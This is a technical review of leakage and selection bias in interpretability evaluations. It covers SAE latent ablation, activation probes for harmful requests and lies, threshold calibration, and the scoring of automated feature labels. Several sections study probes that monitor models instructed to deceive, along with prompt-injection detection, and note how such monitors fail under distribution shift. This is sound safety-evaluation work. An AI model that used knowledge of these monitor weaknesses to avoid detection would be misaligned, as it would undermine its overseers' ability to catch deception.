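Researchers often test whether a latent matters by deleting its contribution at one token and measuring how much the model's next-token predictions change. A latent may fire on hundreds of tokens, and researchers usually choose the one where it fires most strongly. That choice depends on the SAE's activations, so researchers may measure nearly the same latent at different tokens in two SAEs. Noël investigated how much this matters.

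The problem is visible in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs. Noël took six of them for the same layer and paired their latents by the similarity of their decoder directions. Paired latents activated most strongly on the same token in 30% to 48% of cases, depending on which two SAEs were compared. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.9, the figure reached only 60%.

Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights on the same 12 million tokens, so the latent with a given number began as the same direction in each. Each SAE differed in one reasonable choice, such as the learning rate, the number of active latents or the order of the text. On Gemma-2-2B, 13.9% of latents had the same top token in both SAEs of a pair, compared with 3.5% if each top token had been drawn at random from the tokens where the latent fires. On Gemma-3-1B, 11.3% of latents had the same top token.

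Noël then split the variance in the measured effects into parts. One part, the interaction between latent and SAE, is large when a latent seems important in one SAE and unimportant in another. A reader would normally attribute this to a difference in the latent between the SAEs. The correction is to measure all six SAEs at the same tokens. For each latent, Noël chose the tokens where its lowest activation across the six SAEs was highest, so that the latent fires in every SAE. The table gives the interaction as a share of the total variance. The top two rows cover the same latents, 93 on Gemma-2-2B and 53 on Gemma-3-1B, while the bottom row covers only 64 and 36.

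| Where the effect is measured | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Each SAE's own top tokens | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| Shared tokens, first rule | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Shared tokens, second rule | 0.0% | 6.3% |

The first rule favours tokens on which the SAEs already agree, which could exaggerate the improvement. Noël therefore tried a second rule, which takes each SAE's top tokens and ranks them by average activation, again requiring the latent to fire in all six. On Gemma-3-1B, about half of the improvement remained, but the estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 36 latents. The zeros mean the interaction was too small to detect.

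An earlier version of the paper used each SAE's own tokens and concluded that causal importance is not a property of a latent. Noël withdrew that conclusion after making the correction.

Holding out more text would not solve this problem. Even if the SAE were trained without any of the evaluation text, its encoder would still determine the token at which the researcher measures its effect. This differs from ordinary leakage, in which evaluation data influence a fitted component. A larger evaluation set makes agreement on the top token less likely, because it offers more tokens to choose from. When Noël increased the evaluation text from 96 to 1,536 sequences, agreement fell from 18.1% to 10.0% on Gemma-2-2B.

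Noël trained the SAEs on WikiText-103 and evaluated them on WikiText-2. Both datasets draw on the same pool of Wikipedia articles, so the evaluation text may overlap with the training text. Any overlap is unlikely to explain the result, because all six SAEs processed the same tokens and their disagreement nearly vanished when Noël measured them in the same places.

Measuring at the strongest token is reasonable if the claim is about what a latent does where it fires hardest in one SAE. It becomes a problem when someone compares SAEs or states the result as a general property of the latent. The correction covers only latents that fire in all six SAEs at a shared token, which was 55% of those tested on Gemma-2-2B and 35% on Gemma-3-1B. Noël did not test models outside the Gemma family or interventions other than deletion.

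A single token can also distort a reconstruction score. The activation at the first position in a sequence is often huge, and SAEs reconstruct it badly. When Noël included that position, the variance explained by one Gemma Scope SAE fell from 0.863 to −3.5.

### A clean protocol on a safety corpus

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) is a good example of how to keep these choices apart. The paper studies how an SAE's latents respond when someone rewords a prompt or adds irrelevant text to it, and whether the changes affect a probe for harmful requests.

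They began with 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. They grouped exact and near duplicates, then split the groups into sets of 1,200 prompts for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing, each with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. Every reworded version stayed in the same set as its original. The table lists the data used in each later step.

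| Step | Data used |
|---|---|
| Training the SAE | None of this corpus; they used released SAEs |
| Scale of each latent, probe weights | 1,200 original training prompts |
| Layer, penalty and threshold | 300 original validation prompts |
| Latents that respond to a change in wording | Five altered versions of each test prompt |
| Effect of those latents on the probe | Ten other versions of the same prompt |

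Mei and Ma used released SAEs, so they could not have trained the dictionary on their own test prompts. The SAEs' training text might still contain some of those prompts, since the dataset is public. A team that needs to rule this out can write new prompts after the SAE's release date.

They divided each latent's activation by its root-mean-square value over the training prompts and dropped latents that almost never fired. They did not subtract the mean, so inactive latents stayed at zero. The probe was a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. It kept 415 of 65,536 latents for Gemma 3 4B and 862 of 32,768 for Llama 3.1 8B.

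For Llama, Mei and Ma compared three layers on the validation set. Layer 24 had the best AUROC at 0.935, and the other two had 0.919 and 0.918. On the test set, layer 24 scored 0.919. Some drop is normal after choosing the best of several scores. The test set's confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.017, and with that error the best of three equally good and independent probes would score about 0.014 too high on average. The expected drop is smaller here because the three probes share their validation prompts, but the observed drop of 0.016 is still well within chance. If Mei and Ma had chosen the layer on the test set, they would have had no separate score to show that the chosen layer's AUROC was inflated.

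The threshold shows a similar pattern. They set it so that at most 5% of benign validation prompts would trigger the probe, and the test rates were 7.3% for Gemma and 6.0% for Llama. With only 150 benign test prompts, both rates are compatible with a true rate of 5%.

To choose latents, Mei and Ma used five ways of changing a prompt, such as five different irrelevant sentences, with three versions of each. They used one version of each for selection and the other ten versions for scoring. From the 400 latents with the largest average change, they kept up to 20 that responded in at least four of the five selection versions and mostly in the same direction.

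On the ten other versions, the chosen latents moved in the expected direction 88% of the time for Gemma and 87% for Llama. When Mei and Ma chose latents by the size of the change alone, the figures were 82% and 79%. When they chose the 20 latents with the largest effect on the probe in the five selection versions, those latents accounted for 94% and 92% of the total absolute effect on the other ten. Choosing latents by their effect is therefore not a problem as long as the score comes from data not used to choose them.

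This claim is about new versions of the same prompt. Mei and Ma chose a separate set of latents for each test prompt, so the result doesn't show that one fixed set would work for new prompts. To show that, a team would have to choose its latents on the training prompts. Performance also depends on how new the versions are. In a separate test with 27 SAEs and 1,000 everyday prompts, the chosen latents moved in the expected direction 95% of the time on new versions of familiar changes. When Mei and Ma left one type of change out of the selection and tested on it, the figure fell to 85–89%, depending on how strict the selection rule was.

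## Probes: scalers, centring, layer choice and thresholds

Training a probe involves fitting a scaler, training the weights, picking a layer and setting a threshold, whether the input is raw activations, a subspace or a few latents. Some leaks in these steps affect accuracy but not AUROC, so it helps to work out in advance which score a given leak can change.

### What a different scaler does to a linear probe

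On scaled activations, a linear probe computes the score

Σ w_j (x_j − μ_j) / s_j + b,

where μ_j and s_j are the scaler's mean and standard deviation for coordinate j. In terms of the raw activation, the probe's direction has coordinates w_j/s_j, and the rest is a constant.

If the team keeps w and b but swaps in a scaler fitted to other data, the new means μ′_j shift every score by the same amount, Σ w_j (μ_j − μ′_j)/s_j. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores, but prompts near the threshold can change class. New standard deviations can also change the order of the scores, because they change the probe's direction unless they all change by the same factor.

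This example uses a lie probe with two coordinates, weights (1, 1), b = 0 and a threshold of 0. The original scaler has means of 0 and standard deviations of 1. The last two columns of the table replace either the means or the standard deviations with values from a new batch.

| Reply | Activation | Original scaler | Means (1, 0.5) | Standard deviations (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie A | (2, −1) | 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 |
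| Lie B | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest C | (−3, 1) | −2 | −3.5 | −2.75 |
| Honest D | (1, −1.5) | −0.5 | −2 | 0.625 |
| AUROC | | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Using the new means lowers every score by 1.5, so the probe misses lie A. Using the new standard deviations cuts the second coordinate's weight to a quarter of what it was, so honest reply D now scores higher than lie B.

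The usual leak is milder, because the team computes the scaler on all its prompts before training the probe. Without a penalty on the weights, training can undo any rescaling by adjusting w and b, so the predictions are the same. A penalty favours coordinates with a larger scaled spread, because they need smaller weights to have the same effect, so a leaked scaler can influence the probe's direction.

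That influence is normally tiny. If 200 of 1,000 independent prompts are held for evaluation, including them when fitting the scaler typically moves each mean by about 0.016 standard deviations and changes each standard deviation by about 1%. With the harmfulness team's 50 templates, the means shift by nearer 0.05 standard deviations. These figures are consistent with the null results for scalers on ordinary tabular data. They apply when the evaluation prompts come from the same source as the rest. A scaler fitted to a different kind of data can differ much more.

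Whether to scale can matter more than which rows the scaler is fitted to. *The Confidence Manifold* classifies answers as correct or incorrect by their distance to the average activation of each class. This gave an AUROC of 0.47 on raw GPT-2 activations, because a few coordinates with huge values dominated the distances. Scaling each coordinate raised the AUROC to 0.72. The gain was less than 0.02 on four other models.

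### Centring and the penalised intercept

Subtracting a different mean cannot change the AUROC of a trained linear probe, but it can change the probe that training produces. Alpman and Altun (2026) encountered this in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, while testing whether a probe trained on one language model can work on another. They used six models from four families, which gives 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, they recorded both models' activations on 600 unlabelled anchor sentences, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets, and applied it to the probe.

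Alpman and Altun trained probes on 392 prompts from one dataset of prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions, and tested them on 116 prompts from another. Logistic regression reached a median AUROC of 0.835 across the 30 pairs when they centred the training activations on their own mean, and 0.797 when they used the mean of the anchors instead. A difference-of-means probe scored 0.781 with either mean.

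The cause was the solver, liblinear, which penalises the intercept b along with the weights. If the team subtracts an extra vector m from every activation, the probe needs an intercept of b + w·m to give the same scores as before. An unpenalised intercept could take that value and leave the weights unchanged, but the penalty shifts training towards weights that need a smaller intercept, which changes the probe's direction. Subtracting m doesn't affect the difference of means, because m cancels when one class average is subtracted from the other.

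Neither mean used test prompts, so the gap of 0.038 isn't leakage. It is still larger than most scaler effects in this literature, and a team comparing a leaky pipeline with a clean one could mistake it for a scaler effect. An unpenalised intercept avoids the problem.

Centring affects methods based on cosine similarity more, because subtracting a mean changes the angles between activations. Alpman and Altun also tested a method that describes each activation by its cosine similarity to the anchors. On the same prompt-injection test, using 12 of the pairs, the method's median AUROC was 0.43 without centring and 0.61 with it.

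### A refitted scaler in a lie-detection audit

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of scalers on language-model activations. The paper studies how an auditor's success depends on access to a model's internals, the amount of data and the size of the probe. One of its three tasks was to detect lies by four open models: Mistral-Small-3.1 24B, Gemma-3 27B, Llama-3.3 70B and Qwen-2.5 72B.

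The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. For training, Goyal and colleagues used *instructed deception*, in which a user asks whether a statement is true and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer to a statement it otherwise judges correctly. Each model had 5,010 to 5,432 transcripts about roughly 450 statements. The researchers split the data by statement, so that all transcripts about the same statement stayed together, and used 70% of the statements for training.

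The probes were small neural networks with three hidden layers. The simplest version received only the text of the question and reply. Others added a summary of the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, then activations from up to six depths of the model, averaged over the reply. Goyal and colleagues computed the scaler from the training transcripts alone. Their cross-validation folds shared this scaler, which leaked a little information into the scores they used to choose settings.

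They then applied the probes, without retraining, to four sets of other kinds of lie. In two of the sets, the user states a harmful purpose and asks about a dangerous topic, and the model lies either by denying that it knows the answer or by choosing a different option from the one it gives under neutral conditions. A third set contains only the denials from the first. In the fourth, the model misdescribes its own character, for example by claiming to be selfish.

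Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on every set with two scalers. The *source scaler* kept the statistics of the training transcripts, which are all a deployed auditor would have. The *own scaler* used the mean and standard deviation of the new set, but not its class labels. On the self-description set, the two AUROCs agreed to within 0.014 at every level of access. On the other three, they differed by up to 0.03 to 0.04 on average, and by up to 0.11 for a single model. They report only the size of these differences, so it isn't clear which scaler did better.

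Class balance may explain part of the pattern. Lies made up 56% to 60% of the training transcripts for Llama and Gemma, and 60% to 63% of those models' self-description set. In the other sets, the share ranged from 6% to 92%. A coordinate that separates lies from honest replies has its largest spread when the classes are balanced, so a change in balance alters some standard deviations more than others. The format of the replies also changed, from sentences to single letters in one set. Because these probes are nonlinear, new means could also have changed the ranking.

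The source scaler gave the AUROCs below for probes with full access and 3,000 training transcripts. Dashes mark models without data.

| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies knowing the answer | 0.559 | 0.678 | 0.870 | — |
| The same, denials only | 0.623 | 0.689 | 0.624 | — |
| Picks a different option | 0.492 | 0.471 | 0.743 | — |
| Misdescribes itself | 0.806 | — | — | 0.793 |

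The average AUROC is 0.67, down from 0.99 on new statements from the training set-up. This fall of 0.32 is about three times the largest difference between scalers for any single model, and eight times the largest average difference. On the self-description set, the choice of scaler made almost no difference, yet AUROC still fell to about 0.8. The main cause is therefore distribution shift, because the probes learned something about instructed deception that other lies don't share.

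Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe may be detecting the instruction itself. The probe never receives the system prompt, but the model processes it before replying, so the reply's activations can reflect an instruction to deceive. Llama's probe transferred best to the self-description set, where some system prompts also tell the model to lie.

Qwen's 0.870 also looks less impressive beside the 0.624 below it. Every lie in the first set denies knowing the answer, while nearly all of Qwen's honest replies say it does know, so a probe could do well by telling "yes" from "I don't know". The denials-only set removes that cue, but it has only 47 honest replies from Qwen.

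More training data didn't improve transfer to other lies on average. With full access, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised AUROC on instructed deception from about 0.94 to 0.99, while the average on other lies fell from 0.695 to 0.668. Results varied by model, and transfer improved in four of the eleven combinations of model and lie type. A clean test on the training set-up would not have revealed the seven declines.

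### Choosing a layer, a dimension or a run

*The Confidence Manifold* includes a rare check for selection leakage in a probe. Before classifying, the method projects activations onto a few directions chosen for their covariance with the class labels. The standard version always uses eight directions. The check compares it with a nested version, in which an inner loop of three folds chooses the number of directions from ten options and an outer loop of five folds scores the result. The standard version scored 0.910 for Qwen2-7B, against 0.905 for the nested version, and 0.761 for GPT-2-Large, against 0.788.

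The paper concludes that choosing these settings did not inflate its results, but the comparison doesn't fully support this. Fixing the number of directions at eight involves no search within the run, so there was little selection leakage to find. The negative figure is mostly due to eight being a poor choice. In another sweep, GPT-2-Large scored 0.791 with three directions and 0.741 with eight, and the nested version could use fewer than eight. A direct test would pick the number of directions that scores best on the outer folds and compare that score with the nested one.

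Layer choice is a bigger concern, because the paper reports each model at its best layer and the detailed protocol for the nested check lists only dimensions. The likely inflation can be estimated. If m options are equally good and their scores have standard error SE and correlation ρ with each other, the best score is too high by about

SE × √(1 − ρ) × E_m,

where E_m is the expected maximum of m independent standard normal draws. For Qwen2-7B's 28 layers, E_28 is about 2.0. With 817 correct and 817 incorrect answers and an AUROC of 0.94, SE is about 0.006. The inflation would be 0.012 if the layers' scores were independent and 0.004 if their correlation were 0.9. Real differences between layers would reduce it further, since the same few layers would win on any sample.

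The bias from picking the best-scoring option is normally small when there are hundreds of examples per class and the options are highly correlated. With 50 examples per class and a true AUROC of 0.8, it would not be small. Choosing among 32 layers would inflate the score by about 0.09 if the layers were independent and by about 0.03 if their correlation were 0.9.

The nested check did not group its inner folds by question, so the correct and incorrect answers to one question could fall on opposite sides of an inner split. This can't inflate the outer score, but it may have made the inner loop's choices worse.

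Goyal and colleagues' plots show how selecting among runs changes a comparison. They ran every combination of access, data and probe size 64 times, using eight random starts on each of eight random splits. Their line plots show the average of the 64 test scores, and their contour plots show the best. For text-only probes with 2,000 parameters and 3,000 transcripts, the average was 0.777 and the best was 0.806 for Mistral, compared with 0.832 and 0.868 for Qwen.

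Each random split has its own test statements, so the best run may have had an easy test. An auditor who trains one probe should expect the average score. Goyal and colleagues call the best score a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because better probe designs may exist. This would be reasonable if they had chosen the best run on separate data, but the highest of 64 noisy test scores can exceed what that probe would achieve on new transcripts.

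Taking the best run also favours whichever condition is noisier. Text-only scores varied by about 0.01 between runs, while scores with activations varied by a few thousandths. For Mistral, the benefit of full access was 0.206 using the average scores and 0.187 using the best runs. Goyal and colleagues advise reading the contour plots alongside the line plots, and both support their central finding that activations help a great deal.

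Fixing the layer in advance prevents the inflation that comes from selecting one, but the result describes only that depth. Alpman and Altun read every model at 60% of its depth and published a second set of results at 50%. The choice made little difference for harmful requests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the transferred difference-of-means probe scored 0.824 at 60% and 0.667 at 50%.

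Even without leakage, choosing a hyperparameter on data unlike the data a probe will be used on can hurt its performance. Alpman and Altun chose the penalty for logistic regression by cross-validation on the original model and task, and it was often too weak for new data. In one experiment, they trained probes on harmful and benign requests from JailbreakBench and tested them on XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution, using the same model. As the training set grew from 50 to 200 prompts, cross-validation chose weaker penalties and the AUROC of logistic regression fell from 0.979 to 0.958. The AUROC of the difference of means, which has no penalty, stayed at 0.980.

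### Setting the threshold

AUROC needs no threshold, but accuracy, recall and false-alarm rates do. If a team picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the evaluation set, even a probe that outputs pure noise will beat chance. With n examples in each of two equal classes, its expected accuracy is about 0.5 + 0.44/√n, or 0.56 for 50 per class and 0.52 for 500. The formula follows from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

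A threshold set on the wrong data can do far more damage. Alpman and Altun chose a threshold at which 5% of the benign prompts in a prompt-injection dataset would trigger a harmfulness probe. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the false-alarm rate was 31% for transferred probes. It was 27% for probes trained directly on the target model, so transfer between models was not the main problem. The threshold was too low for XSTest's safe prompts, which score higher than ordinary benign ones.

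They then split the safe prompts at random, using 125 to set the threshold and 125 to test it, and repeated this 100 times for each pair of models. The median false-alarm rate was 5.0%. As Alpman and Altun point out, this rate does not measure the quality of the probe. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n benign scores and no scores are tied, a new prompt of the same kind scores above it with probability k/(n + 1), however poor the probe is.

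At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, transferred difference-of-means probes caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts and transferred logistic probes caught 50.7%, compared with 86.0% for difference-of-means probes trained on the target model. With only 125 prompts, the threshold is also imprecise. In about one split in twenty, the transferred difference-of-means probes had a false-alarm rate above 10%, although part of that spread comes from the small test half.

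Calibration prompts therefore need to resemble the traffic the probe will face and be separate from the prompts used to measure the reported false-alarm rate. If a team sets a threshold to give 5% false alarms on 250 safe prompts and then measures the rate on the same 250, the result will be 5% by construction.

### When refitting on unlabelled target data is legitimate

Refitting the scaler on new data to try to correct a misplaced threshold is legitimate only if the same unlabelled inputs would be available in use, as with any transductive fitting. An auditor who receives 2,000 transcripts at once can compute a mean from them, but a monitor that must score each reply as it arrives has no batch to use.

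The batch's class balance also matters. Suppose a team trains a probe on equal numbers of lies and honest replies, and the two groups' average scores are 3 standard deviations apart. With the threshold halfway between them, about 7% of honest replies cause false alarms. In a new batch where only 5% of replies are lies, the average score is 1.35 standard deviations below the threshold purely because there are fewer lies. Refitting the mean raises every score by 1.35, and the false-alarm rate rises to 44%. The team can subtract the 1.35 again if it knows the true balance, but otherwise it can't tell a change in balance from a real drift in the activations.

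Goyal and colleagues used a probe to detect whether a developer had answered a query with a small classifier's response to a different input. They standardised each classifier's hidden activations using all of that classifier's examples, and did this for the test classifiers too. They note that this leaks nothing between the training and test sets, since each classifier belongs to only one of them. But exactly half of the examples were manipulated by design, so the scores apply to an auditor who has a batch of responses from the new classifier, half of them manipulated. The standardisation statistics would be different if the developer tampered with one answer in a hundred.

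A team can often get the benefit without using the evaluation inputs, by fitting on a separate unlabelled batch from the same source. Alpman and Altun fitted their rotation on unlabelled prompts from each task's domain instead of the 600 general sentences. None of these prompts were in the test set, and the average AUROC over four tasks rose from 0.878 to 0.902. Most of the gain came from TruthfulQA, where the new prompts also shared the test prompts' template.

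The score with the source scaler should stay the main result, as it did in the lie-detection audit, with the refitted score beside it. The team should state the size of the batch, its class balance and whether it included the scored inputs. Rescoring subsamples with 1%, 10% and 50% positives would show how much the result depends on class balance. The team also has to decide which scaler the claim rests on before seeing either AUROC, because choosing the better one afterwards is selection leakage, even though neither scaler used a class label.

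## Feature labels: writing them and scoring them

Like any fitted component, a feature label can score too high when tested on the excerpts used to write it. The score can also be too high because the test questions give away their answers, and using new text alone doesn't fix that.

### From firing texts to a score

Automated labelling began with individual neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a set of texts on which a GPT-2 neuron was active and asked it for a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. This test is called *simulation*, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The test texts usually combine random texts with those that activate the neuron most strongly.

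In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a cheaper procedure for describing SAE latents. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and its SAE and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they took 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens where it fired and listed each activation's strength. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to generate a short description of the latent from these excerpts.

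A language model then judged other excerpts, five at a time, using only the description. In *detection*, the judge decides whether the latent fires anywhere in an excerpt. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the description. Both tests cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. For one large SAE on Gemma 2 9B, the median score was 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Randomly assigned labels scored 0.51 on both.

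The two tests can give different results. One latent, labelled as verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise a marked "is" as a linking verb, but the label didn't help it identify which sentences would activate the latent.

### Where the test can share material with the label

The most obvious leak comes from testing a label on the excerpts used to write it. The label can include a detail that those excerpts share by chance, such as "often in football reports", even though a sentence can't memorise 40 excerpts the way a probe with thousands of weights can. That detail helps the judge on those excerpts and misleads it on others.

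It can be hard to tell from a paper whether this happened. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes its test texts as held out, but it also reports using the ten strongest-activating texts both to write each label and as the positive examples for detection. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) mentions an overlap between training and test examples in delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, but doesn't say how large it is. None of the labelling studies discussed here compared the same labels on reused and new excerpts, so they don't show how much reuse inflates the scores.

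Excerpts from the same document can also share names, topics and phrasing, so each document should stay entirely on one side of the split, as with probes.

Teams also compute cut-offs from activations, such as the boundaries between weak and strong firing. Computing them on the test texts is estimation leakage. This leakage should barely move the boundaries when there are thousands of firings, but a number computed this way can reveal the answers if it determines how a test item looks.

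Using one model as both writer and judge isn't leakage in this sense, because no evaluation data enters the label. However, a model may interpret its own phrasing more accurately than a human reader would. Van der Ben and colleagues found no sign of a general advantage for a model's own labels. Their judge, Gemini Flash, gave average detection scores of 0.643 to its own labels and 0.637 to those by GPT-4o mini. On simulation, its own labels scored slightly lower, at 0.740 against 0.753.

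Writing several labels for a feature and reporting only the best score causes selection leakage, which inflates the score more when there are fewer test excerpts. With 100 firing and 100 non-firing excerpts and a true accuracy of 0.76, the standard error is about 0.03. The best of five equally good labels would then score about 0.035 too high if their errors were independent. With 20 firing and five non-firing excerpts, and equal weight on the two groups, it would score about 0.12 too high. Real candidate labels resemble each other, so the inflation should be smaller than these estimates.

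### Labels written from the strongest activations

New documents don't help if the label writer and the judge both see only the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the top excerpts with labels written from excerpts across the whole activation range. They tested both kinds on 100 excerpts where the feature didn't fire and 100 where it did, with ten of the latter from each tenth of the range.

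Labels from the top excerpts were more specific than labels from excerpts across the whole range. They were better at ruling out non-firing excerpts, but they missed more of the weaker activations, and their average scores were lower. For one latent, the label from the top excerpts described buffers as things that separate or protect, while the label from the whole range also covered "buff" and "Buffy". The broader label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, and the narrower one scored 0.80 and 0.74.

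A test that used only top excerpts would have hidden this weakness. Paulo and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for writing labels from top excerpts and scoring them on only a small part of the activation range. Such a score may be fair for a claim about strong activations, but not about everything the latent responds to.

Sampling the whole range doesn't always give a better label. For another latent, the top excerpts led to a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Excerpts from the whole range led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection.

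### Scoring well without the label

Chen asked how well a simple rule could do on these tests without using the label or the text. The main data were fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents. Chen took 500 random latents from one GPT-2 Small SAE, which had 1,001 stored runs by language-model judges. A run typically has 20 firing and five non-firing excerpts. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of firing excerpts the judge accepts and the share of non-firing excerpts it rejects.

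In a firing excerpt, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum. A non-firing excerpt has no activations, so the software marks n tokens chosen by a seeded random draw. It sets n to the average number of tokens per firing excerpt on which the latent fires at all in that run, rounded up. This count includes tokens below the 30% threshold, so non-firing excerpts have 3.6 marks on average and firing excerpts have 1.9.

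Answering "no" when an excerpt has exactly n marks and "yes" otherwise gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language-model judges, which were given the label and the text, averaged 0.838.

That comparison favours the rule, because Chen gave n to the rule but not to the judges. Another rule uses only the unlabelled marks in a run. It answers "yes" if an excerpt has fewer marks than the most heavily marked excerpt. It scored 0.905, but Chen had devised it after seeing the first results. Chen therefore fixed the rule and preregistered a test on 500 other latents from the same SAE, where the rule scored 0.902 and the judges scored 0.844. On 27 runs for Gemma-2-2B, the difference was too uncertain to tell whether the rule or the judges did better.

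Chen had to reconstruct the marks because Neuronpedia stores only the verdicts. A pinned version of the scoring software produced the same marks on every item and reproduced the stored item order in every run.

This problem fits Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of leakage, though the label may be clean. Replacing every excerpt with text that no model had seen would not fix it, because the same code would mark the new excerpts the same way and counting marks would still work. The remedy is to change how the items are built.

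Other pipelines have different cues:

- Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 excerpts are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, which is on the ninth token in 91% of firing excerpts. Predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.
- The version of delphi that Chen examined marks every non-firing 32-token excerpt at the same position. A rule that uses only this position scored 0.978.
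- In the data published by Bills and colleagues, the five strongest sequences for each neuron come first. Predicting activity throughout those five gave an average correlation of 0.227 for 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulation. GPT-4 did not see the order, so this shows a cue in the data, not one that GPT-4 used.

SAEBench's detection test shows excerpts without marks, so a rule based on marks has nothing to work with.

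### Whether the judges used the cues

A cue inflates a judge's score only if the judge uses it. To test whether judges did, Chen gave each non-firing excerpt the marks of a firing excerpt of the same length, which reduced the counting rule's score to 0.499. Llama-3.1-70B's score differed by only 0.001 between the two versions. Gemma-3-27B scored 0.028 higher without the cue, although a quarter of its replies were unreadable.

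It is less clear whether Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the original judges, used the position of the marks. It accepted firing excerpts 24 percentage points less often when their centre token was unmarked, but those excerpts may have been harder to judge. Difficulty is a less likely explanation because Llama's acceptance rate fell by only 4 points on the same items. The provider has retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Chen couldn't run it on the corrected marks.

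Chen also tested whether the centred excerpts change the ranking of latents, using Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. For 49 latents, Jev's simulation scores on the stored excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on new excerpts and 0.51 with the scores of the centre-token rule. Under the preregistered criterion, this did not show that the cue had distorted the ranking, but the test may not be sensitive enough to rule out distortion. When Chen planted a centre cue in real data, the test never detected harm, but the planted cue had hardly changed the ranking.

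Chen's results also do not overturn published comparisons between dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 and 0.73 for a large and a small SAE on Gemma 2 9B. When Chen removed the mark cues, the gap between the two SAEs changed by 0.004. But Chen's judge did not reproduce the published gap even with the original marks, so this is weak evidence that the published gap is right.

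Jev's results also show that a judge can use a label when position is uninformative. Chen cut new 64-token excerpts at random positions, which reduced the centre-token rule's correlation to 0.003. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between latents, and the correct label did better for 46 of the 49 latents. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 with the correct labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

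Jev had scored 0.478 on the stored excerpts. The difference seems to come from excerpt length rather than centring. In a further experiment that varied the two separately, shorter excerpts raised the score by 0.084, and centring lowered it by 0.006.

A label-free rule measures how high anyone could score without the label, and a shuffled label measures how high this particular judge scores without it. Chen counts a score as evidence about a label only if it beats the best label-free rule on the same items and the shuffled-label score does not beat that rule. In simulation, a judge can raise its score just by telling active texts from inactive ones, so Chen recommends also reporting how well the predictions rank tokens within each text.

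### How much the score changes between runs

Comparing runs can't reveal cues present in every run. Van der Ben and colleagues studied what does vary between runs, using SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed the source of the text, the random draw of excerpts, the model that writes the label, and the label's wording, one at a time.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. It is 1 if each latent gets the same score every time, and they regard values below 0.5 as poor. Each cell lists Pythia first and Apertus second.

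| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text source (four) | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw of excerpts (five) | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model writing the label (two) | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording (original and three paraphrases) | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a label barely changed simulation or detection scores, but drawing new excerpts greatly changed the scores of individual latents. For one Pythia latent, five draws led to almost identical labels, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, so the variation must come mainly from the test texts. Some of the variation between text sources may be real, since a latent for program code should behave differently on Wikipedia.

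Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that these choices account for more variance than the SAE's design. In their detailed results, design accounted for 3% or less of the variance, except in detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15%. Some comparisons between SAEs are still meaningful because noise in individual latents averages out. Pythia's average detection score, for example, stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws. A claim about one latent, or a list of the ten best-explained latents, is much less reliable.

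The simulation results need more caution. Pythia's average over 239 latents ranged from −0.124 to 0.522 between draws. If the draws for different latents were independent, each average would have a standard error of only about 0.02. Something must have changed for many latents at once, and the paper doesn't identify it. The simulation prompt also calls for one number per text instead of one per token, so each correlation is computed from far fewer values than usual, and these figures may not apply to ordinary simulation.

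Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and reporting the text source, the sampling method, the number of draws, the model that wrote the labels and a measure of stability.

### Separate articles for writing and testing

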